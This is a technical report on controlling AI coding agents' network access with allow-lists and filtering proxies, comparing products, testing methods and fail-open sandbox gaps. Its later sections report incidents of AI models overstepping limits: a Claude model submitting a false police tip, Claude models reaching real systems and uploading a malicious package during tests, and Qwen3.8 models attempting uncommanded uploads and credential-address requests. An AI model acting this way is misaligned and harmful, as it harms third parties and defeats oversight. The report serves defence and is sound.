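Traffic patterns reveal only some harmful activity, and often only after the agent has sent the data. An allow-list blocks connections to unlisted destinations before the agent can send them any data. This works only if every connection passes through a point that enforces the list, usually a filtering proxy.

### One request through a filtering proxy

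*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, from the software consultancy INNOQ, describes a small working example in which one of the firm's developers runs coding agents in a virtual machine on a Mac. The widely used proxy program Squid runs on the Mac itself, outside the virtual machine. An agent might, for example, try to install a JavaScript package from registry.npmjs.org.

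1. A firewall in the virtual machine closes the direct route. It drops all outgoing traffic except name lookups, connections to local test containers, and connections to port 8888 on the Mac, where the proxy listens.
2. The package installer finds the proxy's address in its settings and sends it a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a connection to registry.npmjs.org on port 443.
3. The proxy checks that the port is 443 and looks for the domain in a text file of permitted names.
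4. If the name is there, the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions. The installer sets up TLS with the registry through this connection, so the proxy can't read the contents.
5. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses the request and records the refusal in its log.

The CONNECT request gives the proxy the destination's name in readable form, so Encrypted Client Hello doesn't hide it from the proxy. The firewall matters as much as the proxy, because without it programs could bypass the list by connecting directly. The developer plans to tighten the exception for name lookups, since they can carry data out.

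Closing the direct route breaks some legitimate software. Claude Code's optional sandbox, which restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, uses the same design. Anthropic warns that most database drivers and plain SSH ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from the sandbox even to a permitted host. The error message helps to distinguish this problem from a blocked host. If the host is blocked, a program that uses the proxy gets a refusal from it, while a program that ignores the proxy usually reports that the network is unreachable, whether or not the host is permitted.

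Claude Code's proxy also checks which addresses a permitted name resolves to. It refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to the address where cloud servers obtain their credentials.

A good log records which rule decided each request. A sample log in Docker's *Network policies* lists eight requests to registry.npmjs.org allowed by the rule `*.npmjs.org`, and three requests to an internal company server refused by the default policy. If a refusal was a mistake, the defender can see which rule to change.

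### How finely a rule can be written

A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can filter by domain and port. To filter by HTTP method (whether a request fetches data or submits it) or by path (the part of a web address after the domain), the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. To filter by the program making the request, it needs information from the agent's machine. Finer rules therefore require more access to the user's data and more set-up.

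The table gives the defaults and the finest rules in four companies' documentation.

| Product | Access by default | Finest rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, cloud version | None for the agent, but full access for the scripts that prepare its environment | A domain, with an option to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user chooses Open, Balanced or Locked Down before the first run | A domain and port, or an IP address and port for non-web TCP |
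| NVIDIA's NemoClaw | A short baseline list, plus common package and model sites | A path on one host, for one port, program and method |
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Sandbox off; once on, an empty list and a prompt for each new host | A domain and port |

OpenAI offers three starting lists for Codex: an empty one, one for common dependencies, and one that permits everything. The common dependencies list has 71 domains, mostly package indexes and code hosts, but it also includes google.com and microsoft.com, which cover far more than downloads. Restricting requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only retrieve information, greatly reduces how much an agent can send. It can also interfere with ordinary work, because Git uses POST even to download code over HTTPS.

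Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a small virtual machine. Docker's *Local policy* describes the Balanced policy as allowing model providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, and blocking everything else. The Locked Down policy also blocks the model provider, so an agent can't start work until someone allows access to the provider. All web traffic goes through a proxy. Users can also allow other TCP connections, such as SSH, by address and port, but no rule can unblock UDP.

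NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a baseline policy that lets only OpenClaw's own program contact the package registry at registry.npmjs.org, and only through GET requests on port 443. A rule that specified only the domain would also let the agent publish packages there and let any other program in the sandbox contact the registry. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent*, NemoClaw identifies the program by its location and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the program's contents, so an altered copy no longer matches.

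Filtering by program is less precise for interpreters. A rule that permits Node, which runs JavaScript programs, applies to every script Node runs. A path or method limit still helps in that case.

Some services need rules that no general-purpose proxy offers. A rule for github.com permits every repository on GitHub, though an agent usually needs only one. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers sends all Git traffic through a special proxy that checks the repository and the branch. This prevents pushes to the wrong repository or branch, but a company would have to build a similar proxy for each service it wanted to control this closely.

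A rule can also be temporary. When Claude Code's auto mode and sandbox are both on, Claude lists the extra hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. Approval allows access to those hosts for that command only, so a host needed once doesn't stay on the list.

An allow-list copied from one product to another may permit different destinations, because products combine rules and read wildcards differently. If a list permits *.example.com but denies uploads.example.com, Docker's sandboxes block the upload site, since a deny rule takes precedence wherever it appears. In the Azure sandboxes covered by Microsoft's *Control egress*, the first matching rule applies, so the upload site stays open if the broader rule comes first. Docker's *.example.com also excludes example.com itself, while Squid's .example.com includes it.

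Defaults also change quickly. In early 2026 Docker's sandboxes permitted all web traffic except to private and local addresses. In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* listed GitHub and Telegram among NemoClaw's default destinations, but by July neither was in the baseline. A company that relies on defaults should recheck them after each update.

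### Watching before enforcing

A company often doesn't know which destinations its agents need. It can find out by running the list in a logging mode, which records the requests the list would have blocked but lets them through.

*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) explains how to write and enforce an allow-list in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in September 2026 and advises against using it in production. The example is an agent that checks invoices and needs two services, one for payment records and one for vendor information.

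1. The developer writes a policy that permits the two exact hostnames and denies everything else.
2. The developer attaches the policy to the agent in Audit mode and gives the agent its usual work.
3. Someone reviews each destination in the log that the policy doesn't permit. A second payment server might belong on the list, while an unfamiliar upload site needs an explanation.
4. The developer switches the policy to Enforced mode, then checks that a permitted request succeeds and a forbidden one fails.

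The policy doesn't cover the connections that Foundry itself needs, which Microsoft permits separately. "Deny everything else" therefore applies only to the agent's application traffic.

Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* describes a similar "dry-run" logging mode for a data platform, which also has an exception. If an administrator turns it on only for model serving, the platform still blocks forbidden calls to outside models. To log those calls without blocking them, the administrator has to select all products.

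Like a learned profile, an allow-list based on a short observation period leaves out destinations that only infrequent jobs use. DevToCash's *Build a Network Policy Agent* (2026) gives the example of a monthly billing job that fails once a company starts blocking unlisted traffic, and nobody notices until the first of the month.

The same problem affects agents, but the number of tasks matters more than the number of days. Suppose one task in 100 needs a particular package site. If tasks are independent, the chance that the company sees no such task in *n* runs is 0.99 to the power *n*.

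| Runs observed | Chance of missing the site |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

Many sites may be this rare. If an agent needs 20 of them, each in a different one per cent of tasks, the company should expect to miss about one after 300 runs. It can miss fewer by deliberately running unusual tasks, such as a software update, a new sign-in or one that needs an uncommon library.

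Logging mode also blocks no connections, so the log can't include the new destinations that an agent may try after being blocked. The first weeks of enforcement therefore deserve almost as much attention as the observation period.

A company can instead block everything at first and permit destinations as the agent needs them. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, recall an earlier demonstration that used this method with Claude Code. Blocking first interrupts work more often, but the agent can't send data to an unknown server while the company is still learning which destinations it needs. It also makes people justify each addition, whereas a reviewer with a long log may accept most of it. Blocking first is probably better for an agent with one narrow job. A logging period suits a team that already uses agents for many kinds of work, as long as it keeps sensitive data away from them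 until enforcement begins.

### A list for one project

The list below is for the example at the start of this report, in which Claude Code adds a database library to a Python game. It is written for a company that can filter by program and method. Every entry uses HTTPS on port 443.

| Destination | Program | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Claude Code | GET, POST | Model calls, without which the agent can't work |
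| claude.ai and platform.claude.com | Claude Code | GET, POST | Signing in and renewing the sign-in |
| pypi.org | Package installer | GET | Finding the available versions of a package |
| files.pythonhosted.org | Package installer | GET | Downloading the package itself |
| github.com | Git | GET, POST | Fetching and pushing the game's code |
| docs.example.org | Page fetcher | GET | Reading the database library's manual |
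| Anything else | Any | None | Refused and logged |

The company can remove the second row if it uses an API key, a secret code that identifies its account, instead of signing in. If it gets Claude through another provider, it also needs that provider's address on the list. Anthropic advises these customers to keep api.anthropic.com too, because the page fetcher still contacts it by default to check whether a site is safe.

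The list omits some destinations on purpose. The company installs Claude Code's updates itself, so the agent doesn't need the update servers. The list also omits the public file-sharing site from the Chaser Systems test, since most work on the game doesn't involve publishing files. If a user asks for an upload, someone can permit that site for that task only.

Few products could enforce every column. INNOQ's proxy would use only the seven domain names. Claude Code's own sandbox would do much the same for shell commands, but it doesn't cover the page fetcher. The package installer is a Python program, so a rule for it might also apply to any other Python script.

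Seven names may be enough. INNOQ's developer has only 12 entries and rarely changes them. That list works because the developer's agents don't search the web while they code, and the developer does research separately with a chatbot in a browser. GitLab's optional list of recommended domains for coding agents has about 170 entries and is off by default. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that an agent could use those domains to send data out. A project that needs only three of them is safer if it allows just those three.

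### Keeping the list with the code

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends starting with Docker's Balanced preset and putting any extra domains in a small file in the project's repository. The guidance is provisional and is part of a trial by the university's software operations staff.

If the allow-list is kept in the repository, developers add a new domain through a merge request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it takes effect for everyone. The colleague can ask, for example, why a game suddenly needs a file-sharing site. The repository also records who added each entry, when and why. If developers add domains with one-off commands instead, the exceptions build up on individual machines where nobody else can see them.

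If the allow-list is kept in the repository, the agent can usually edit it. It might add a domain just because a command failed without it. Review can prevent this only if new entries have no effect until a person approves them, so the program that applies the list should read an approved copy, not the one in the agent's working folder.

Products differ in whether projects and developers can loosen central rules. GitLab lets administrators set a baseline list for all projects. In flexible mode, a project's file can add permitted domains. In strict mode, GitLab ignores those additions, but the project can still block more domains. When an organisation requires Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code ignores any repository settings that would loosen it. Docker's organisation-wide policies replace a developer's local rules entirely.

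Strict central control prevents careless additions, but a team then has to ask an administrator before its agent can read a new manual. A reasonable compromise lets projects add ordinary documentation and package sites through merge requests, and requires central approval for sites that accept uploads.

### When enforcement fails unnoticed

Even a correct allow-list has no effect if the program that enforces it isn't running. GitLab runs its agents on build servers and uses a sandbox to restrict their network access. If the sandbox is missing or can't start, GitLab by default runs the agent without it, and the agent can contact any destination the server can reach. The only sign is a warning in the job's log, which people seldom read when a job has succeeded.

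If the sandbox is missing, GitLab by default runs the job without it, which engineers call failing open. GitLab chose this so that work could continue, but administrators can now make the job fail instead. Even with that setting, GitLab only checks that a command with the sandbox's name is present, and a project that supplies its own software image decides what that command does. GitLab therefore recommends a separate firewall around the build servers, which would still apply if the sandbox didn't.

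On a user's machine, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem. A setting called failIfUnavailable makes Claude Code exit instead.

Failing closed is safer but can also lock out the defender. INNOQ's firewall rules disappeared when the virtual machine restarted, so the developer wrote a service to reload them. A colleague suggested cutting off the whole network if the service failed. The developer tried this, but the network was the only way into the virtual machine, and the attempt made the machine unusable. The developer settled for a flashing red warning at the command prompt.

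Other failures come from settings that look right:

- A Docker user can select the Open and Balanced policies together. Docker explains that Open already permits everything, so Balanced then restricts nothing. Some older Docker accounts also still permit every destination by default.
- When a user moves a local sandbox to Docker's cloud, the rules they added locally stay behind, according to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*.
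- In InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, the author tested a Linux service setting that was supposed to cut off a program's network access. In a service run by an ordinary user, it let all the traffic through.
- A formatting mistake can disable a policy. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* reports that GitHub released a checker for its Copilot policy files in September 2026 because malformed files could prevent enforcement.

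In each case, someone who read only the list of permitted domains would have thought that the agent was restricted.

### Two requests that test a rule

The basic test is to send two requests from where the agent's commands run. The request to a forbidden destination must fail, and the request to a permitted one must succeed.

| Permitted request | Forbidden request | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
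| Succeeds | Fails | The list is active on this route |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing is enforcing the list |
| Fails | Fails | The proxy or network is down, or the list is too narrow |
| Fails | Succeeds | The wrong list is in force, or the permitted site is down |

Testing an allow-list takes both a permitted request and a forbidden one, because a forbidden request would also fail if the network were down. The forbidden site should be one that normally responds, since a request to an offline site would fail even without the list. Microsoft's guide to its Azure sandboxes uses example.com as the forbidden site and GitHub's API as the permitted one. The tester then checks the log to confirm that the policy allowed one request and blocked the other.

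Asking the agent to visit a forbidden site isn't enough to test an allow-list, because the model may decline. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) asked an agent on Microsoft Foundry to open a salary file that it had no permission to read, and the model refused. Wiggers then tried to read the file directly with the agent's access rights, and the storage service denied the request. Only the second result showed that the permissions worked, since a different prompt might have changed the model's answer.

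Docker has a command that reports whether the current policy would permit a given destination. This is a quick way to find mistakes in a list, but it can't replace a real request because it doesn't show that the agent's traffic goes through the proxy. INNOQ's developer tested this separately by trying to connect without the proxy, which should fail even for a permitted site.

The test has to cover each tool that can open a connection. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to its page fetcher or to the tool servers it starts on the user's machine, so a successful test from the shell doesn't show whether the allow-list restricts those tools. Anthropic recommends putting the whole of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine if one boundary has to cover everything. The tester also has to ask Claude to run the test command, because a command that the user types into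 Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox.

Testing too soon after a rule change can also mislead a tester. After Wiggers withdrew the agent's permission to read some files, six more reads succeeded over about a minute. Microsoft allows ten minutes for such changes. To stop an agent immediately, Wiggers recommends a control that every request must pass through. A filtering proxy can do this for network connections. Changes to local network rules in Docker take effect immediately, but a tester using another product may need to wait and try again.

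A successful test shows only that the rule works on that machine at that time. Roy and Narang point out that a rule on one developer's laptop may be missing from the next. A restart, an update or a new software image can also remove a working rule. The simplest protection is to send both requests automatically before every agent run and stop the run if either gives the wrong result.

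## Why reliable allow-lists are hard to build for agents

An allow-list can pass both test requests and still be a poor list. The tests show that the proxy enforces the entries, but someone has to choose those entries before the agent has decided where to go. Even if that person correctly predicts every site the agent will need, the agent can still do harm at one of those sites.

### Work that nobody can list in advance

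Suppose a company's agent rebuilds the Python game every night. It fetches the code from github.com, installs the same packages from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, and runs the tests. A defender could write an allow-list after one run, and any new destination would be worth investigating.

Suppose a developer asks the agent which database library is least likely to lose data when a computer crashes. The agent runs a search, follows a link to a benchmark, then visits a mailing list, a bug report and a university page. Not even the developer could have named these sites beforehand.

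A research task also needs many more sites, so small gaps in the list matter more. The table shows how often a task would run without hitting a blocked site if each site it needs had the same independent chance of being on the list.

| Chance that a needed site is on the list | Build job with 3 destinations | Research task with 40 destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 67% |
| 95% | 86% | 13% |
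| 90% | 73% | 1% |

One blocked page rarely ruins a research task, because the agent can read another. But the answer then depends on which sites the company happened to approve, and the user may not realise this. The agent should at least report which pages it couldn't open.

Tuist's *The network is the open side of the sandbox* argues that a fixed list goes stale as soon as an agent's job changes, and that companies end up permitting too much or too little. Tuist, which makes tools for software developers, built an alternative called Condukt. Its proxy applies fixed rules first, then sends any request they don't cover, along with the last few messages of the session, to a second language model that decides whether the request fits the work. If no decision arrives in time, the proxy refuses the request.

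Tuist says each decision takes between half a second and two seconds. If each of the 40 connections in an average coding run needed one, the run would take 20 to 80 seconds longer. Condukt reduces the delay by reusing its decision about a host for the rest of the session, but this means it doesn't judge later requests to that host. Tuist worries most about prompt injection, because the second model reads some of the same material as the agent and the same planted text could mislead both. Tuist would like to see small, fast models trained only for this job.

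Splitting the work between two agents is simpler. One reads the open web but has no private files or passwords, and the other has the company's code but can reach only a few destinations. INNOQ's developer already does much the same by hand. The research agent's notes may contain planted instructions, but the coding agent that reads them can still reach only those few destinations. This is probably the best approach for most companies, because nobody has to predict which sites the research will need and no second model has to approve every request.

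### Permission for one account covers the whole service

Suppose the company keeps the game's test data in storage it rents from Amazon. A developer adds `*.amazonaws.com` to the list so the agent can fetch it. Anyone can rent storage under that domain, so the entry also lets the agent connect to storage rented by millions of strangers.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns against such wildcards and recommends allowing the exact name of the resource the agent needs. This works well when a provider gives each customer a separate name, but it doesn't help with a site like github.com, where every customer uses the same domain and the account name appears only in the path.

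PromptArmor, a security company, suggests checking whether outsiders can get their own addresses under a domain, whether it accepts content from account holders, and whether someone the approving company has no reason to trust controls it. Even a service with an excellent reputation can be a poor choice for an agent with confidential files, because any service that accepts content from the public can receive leaked data.

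The most direct response is to limit agents to specific URL paths. Each service needs its own rules, so it makes sense to start with the two or three services that host many accounts and that the company's agents use daily.

Separate credentials can also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. An agent whose account can write to only one repository can't damage the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter setup for tests of its models' hacking skills. These tests start with no internet access except one connection to the model, and Anthropic keeps the access keys outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't leak them. But credentials only limit what the agent can do with the company's accounts, and it can still reach other people's accounts on the same service.

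### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, says that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, Claude reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. It wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields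 empty and submitted the form. A filter marked the tip as spam, so the police never investigated it. Anthropic discovered the episode on 28 September, 72 days later.

Almost nothing about this connection would have looked suspicious in a flow record. The website was genuine and the message was short. The site was new to the agent, but so was every other site, because the test picked pages at random. An allow-list that let the agent read the site would also have allowed the agent to send the tip, unless the rule limited what the agent could do there.

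Anthropic's rules for Claude forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. Whoever wrote these rules had the same difficulty as someone writing an allow-list, who must think of each case in advance. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw Claude submit forms it shouldn't have in two public tests and in internal use. This generally happened because the instructions were ambiguous or a fault prevented Claude from using dummy forms.

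A rule that allowed only GET requests would very probably have stopped the tip, because such forms normally use POST. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the index at pypi.org, during a security test. The same limit addresses this case. The example list in the previous section lets the package installer download from PyPI but not publish there.

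Method limits are less useful for an agent that has to submit forms, such as one that books travel or files expense claims, because a request's method doesn't show whether the form is honest. Content inspection, in which a proxy decrypts and examines each request, could in principle distinguish honest forms from false ones. However, most inspection of outgoing data looks for secrets such as passwords and customer records, and the false tip contained none. Catching it would have required recognizing that Claude had witnessed nothing. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in its report. That is a good sign, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many new ones the tools would catch.

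In the meantime, Anthropic took the blunter step of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that access will be restored only after Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic also stopped running some public tests and moved others to offline versions.

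Tests are best run on an offline copy of a website, since a form on the copy has no real recipient. When the user wants a real booking, the agent has to use the live site, and a company can require a person to approve each submission to a police force, court or other public body. Such submissions should be rare enough that people will still read them.

### Packages and links that lead to other sites

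A developer who approves one library often also approves the packages it depends on. Suppose the database library for the game depends on 12 other packages, each with its own maintainers. Most of them come from the same package index, so they add no new domains. But one has an installation script that downloads a ready-made component from its maintainer's website. The proxy blocks the download, and the installation fails. The developer now has to decide whether to trust a site they had never heard of.

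Redirects cause a similar problem. A web server can answer a request with a different address for the page, which the page fetcher then contacts. The manual at docs.example.org might have moved to another domain, or its download link might lead to a content delivery network. The proxy should check each new address as if the agent had chosen it, because permitting the first site doesn't make the next one safe. This is safe but breaks many harmless links. If the developer then permits the entire content delivery network, the list covers thousands of unrelated customers.

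The best solution for packages is a mirror, a copy that the company keeps on its own server. Staff check each library and its dependencies once, then put the approved versions on the mirror. The agent then needs one internal address instead of pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and the maintainer's website. Agents should be able to download from the mirror but not upload to it. The OpenAI agents mentioned at the start of this report passed messages through a package repository, and a read-only mirror would have given them nowhere to leave those messages.

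A mirror moves the difficult decision about what to trust to the staff who fill it. If they copy a malicious package, every agent can install it from a trusted address. They can wait a week before copying a new release, since other users may discover a problem in that time, but the delay also applies to urgent security fixes. Copies of manuals also work well if someone updates them, but a copy is usually useless for research into this week's news.

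### Approvals that build up

Most allow-lists start short and grow when an agent stops to ask for access to a new site and the developer approves it so that the work can finish. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Those prompts covered many kinds of action, so the rate for new sites could be different. If it were the same and every approval were permanent, 200 prompts for new sites would add 186 entries to the list.

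Many of those approvals may have been right at the time. But the developer was deciding whether the agent needed the site for the current task, and a permanent entry gives every later task access too. Removing the entry produces no visible benefit and might break something, so people have little incentive to do it. There seem to be no published figures on how often companies prune their agents' allow-lists. The nearest evidence is Dhananjeyan and U's finding that most exclusions from detection rules stay in force for years.

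Approving a destination for a single task, as in Claude Code's auto mode, is the best protection. For permanent entries, a company can use the proxy's log to delete any destination that no agent has contacted for, say, 90 days. How well this works depends on how busy the agents are. If one task in 100 needs a particular site, how often agents contact it depends on how many tasks they run.

| Tasks per day | Tasks in 90 days | Chance that the site goes unused and loses its entry |
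|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 180 | 16% |
| 5 | 450 | 1% |

Pruning allow-list entries by age in days would often remove ones that a lone developer still needs, though a busy team could do it safely. Counting tasks instead of days would treat both alike.

Automatic pruning also misses the entries that matter most. For example, `*.amazonaws.com` would never expire, because some agent uses it nearly every day. A person has to check which names under the wildcard the agents contacted and replace the wildcard with those names.

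### The same task at four levels of access

All these difficulties are reasons for a company to lengthen its allow-list, while the usual argument for a shorter one is that it exposes less. The table compares four levels of access for a task in which the agent adds the database library, reads its manual and pushes the finished game.

| Access | How the task goes | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
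| None, apart from model calls | The agent writes the code from what the model already knows; a person installs the library, tests the game and pushes it | The data in the model calls |
| A narrow list of seven names | The agent finishes, unless the library needs a site that isn't listed | The data in the model calls, and the accounts on the code host |
| A broad preset, such as OpenAI's 71 domains | The agent seldom stops | Every service in the preset, including several that accept uploads |
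| Open access | The network rules never stop the agent | Any server in the world, including one that an attacker set up this morning |

No published study seems to have run the same task at all four levels, so the time lost at each level can only be estimated. Suppose the narrow list interrupts 15% of tasks and the broad preset 3%, and each interruption wastes ten minutes. The narrow list then wastes an extra 1.2 minutes per task on average. If a leak of the company's data would take 1,000 hours of work to deal with, the narrow list is worthwhile if it prevents at least one leak in every 50,000 tasks. If the game is a hobby project with no secrets, and a leak would take only an hour to deal with, the list would have to prevent one leak in every 50 tasks, so the broad preset would be the sensible choice.

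The number of domains is a poor measure of exposure. Fifty documentation sites that only publish pages may add less risk than one file-sharing site. The largest improvement probably comes from replacing open access with any reasonable list, since this rules out servers that an attacker owns. Going from the preset list to seven domains brings a smaller gain, and much of it depends on whether the seven include a service that accepts uploads from the public, as they do here because the agent has to push the code.

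The best evidence on open access is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it access to the real internet. In nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests. The model was doing a hacking task without its usual safeguards, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary coding. But the target was inside the simulation, so the task may hardly have needed open access, which greatly increased exposure.

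### Which remedies to adopt first

For a coding agent with private files, mirrors and separate credentials for a restricted account are probably the best place to start. A mirror removes destinations from the allow-list, and a restricted account limits the damage if the proxy fails or someone approves the wrong site. Neither measure requires the company to read its staff's prompts.

Task-specific lists suit work that falls into a few recurring types, such as fixing bugs or updating packages, where each type can have its own short list. They are less useful when the agent's jobs are rarely alike, because someone has to write a new list for each job, probably in a hurry.

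Method and path limits are more precise but usually depend on decryption. A company could decrypt only its connections to services that hold many customers' accounts and leave the rest encrypted. Content inspection also needs access to decrypted traffic, and it takes much more judgment. It's good at finding things the company can describe exactly, such as its own access keys. Paraphrased text from a confidential document is much harder to recognise, and a false statement is harder still. Content inspection works best as an additional check on the few destinations that accept uploads.

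### How much destination control is worth

Security specialists disagree about how much this effort achieves. PromptArmor calls the domain allow-list "the primary defense" against prompt injection that aims to send data out. The main argument for this view is that the proxy doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it. Even if the planted text fools the model and the user approves the action without reading it, the data still can't go to an unlisted server. Anthropic makes a similar case for controlling an agent's environment, since approval fatigue makes supervision through approval prompts unreliable.

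Four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) support this view. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A firewall that blocked all connections by default would have prevented them, whether or not the model treated its environment as a simulation. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

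Tuist takes the opposite view. It thinks the right question is "does this request make sense for what this session is doing", not whether the hostname is on a list. The false tip, for example, went to a legitimate website, and the malicious upload to PyPI would also pass a list that checks only names. As a company gets better at blocking unknown servers, a larger share of the remaining harm will go through permitted ones, so a long log of refused connections can make the company feel safer than it is.

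Both sides could cite Anthropic's decision in October to refuse all live access. This was the strictest form of default refusal, but Anthropic didn't try to write a better list, and no list would have suited a test that visits random pages.

Much of the disagreement about allow-lists arises because people have different agents in mind. A coding agent usually holds valuable data and needs few destinations, so blocking everything not on the list cuts it off from nearly every server an attacker could own and interferes little with its work. It is hard to think of another single measure that protects it as well. An agent that fills in forms or writes to people can do most of its harm at the sites it has to reach, so limits on its actions and accounts matter more than the list.

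Nobody seems to have compared allow-lists with separate credentials or content inspection on the same set of attacks, so any ranking of these defenses is partly guesswork. A company can get some evidence from its own records. For each confirmed harmful action, including attempts the proxy blocked, it can note whether the destination was on the list at the time. If most were, a shorter list won't help much unless it drops those services, and the company would do better to restrict what its agents can do on them.

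## Checking where an agent got an address: the Qwen3.8 case

A defender can check where an agent got an address. Unlike an allow-list, this provenance check doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which sites the agent may contact. It became a practical concern in autumn 2026, when people found models from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family requesting addresses on Alibaba's cloud that nobody had given them.

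### One upload attempt in a sandbox

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported the best-known case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. InsiderLLM points out that an agent's commands can reach the internet wherever the model is running, though companies often choose open-weight models because they believe their data will then stay in-house.

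*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model handled a task from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The task was to write a rule to detect malicious file downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its DNS settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before the attempt, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

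The sandbox had no route to the outside, so nothing left it. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls.

An allow-list would have blocked this connection, since no detection rule requires a storage account in Beijing. A rule that permitted only GET requests would also have blocked it, because the model used PUT, which uploads data.

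Cohere looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and having it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy, a different address from the one in Beijing.

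Cohere interprets the requests for the access-key address as attempted credential theft. That reading may be too strong, because the address appears throughout public documentation for cloud servers, and a model that has to finish a download command will produce addresses it has often seen. The percentages also apply only once a download command has begun, so they don't show how often the model would begin one.

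### What other people measured

Users had noticed something similar two months earlier. InsiderLLM cites an August post on the forum Hacker News about Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the family. In one session, the model requested signed Alibaba storage addresses 16 times instead of the documentation page it had named. A signed address contains a code that grants temporary access to a file. Another user wrote a plug-in just to block these addresses and recorded 367 attempts to contact them.

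After Cohere's report, several groups tried to find out how common the behaviour was. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, searched its records for the Alibaba domain. It found requests to the file proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, repeated Cohere's unfinished-command test on a larger scale, with 93,000 completions and varied prompts. A third group ran the models as agents in a sandbox 170 times and published every run.

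In the most detailed study, researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B without a network connection 512 times. When the model requested a page, they returned a fake 403 error, the code a website uses to refuse access, and recorded what the model tried next.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's evaluations | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Upload attempt in fewer than 1 of 100,000 calls |
| Zenity's unfinished commands | Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8%) |
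| Zenity's unfinished commands | Two Qwen3.6 models | No Alibaba addresses |
| Sandbox repetition | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Invented addresses in 5 of 20 runs |
| Sandbox repetition | Qwen3.8-27B | Invented addresses in 3 of 20 runs |
| Sandbox repetition, all 170 runs | Both models | No uploads |
| Refused pages | Qwen3.8-27B | Request to the invented file proxy in 74 of 512 runs (14.5%) |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tests measured different things. Cohere counted uploads among all calls, including the great majority in which the model had no reason to contact anything. The 512-run study counted page requests made after the model had met an obstacle, when an agent looks for another route. In the sandbox repetition, only a few of the invented addresses were on Alibaba's cloud.

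Nobody has reproduced the upload itself, but the group's 170 runs were too few to test Cohere's account. If each run had 50 calls, the group would have observed 8,500 calls. At one upload per 100,000 calls, the chance of seeing at least one would have been only about 8%. The requests to the file proxy are much better established, since users and several research groups found them separately.

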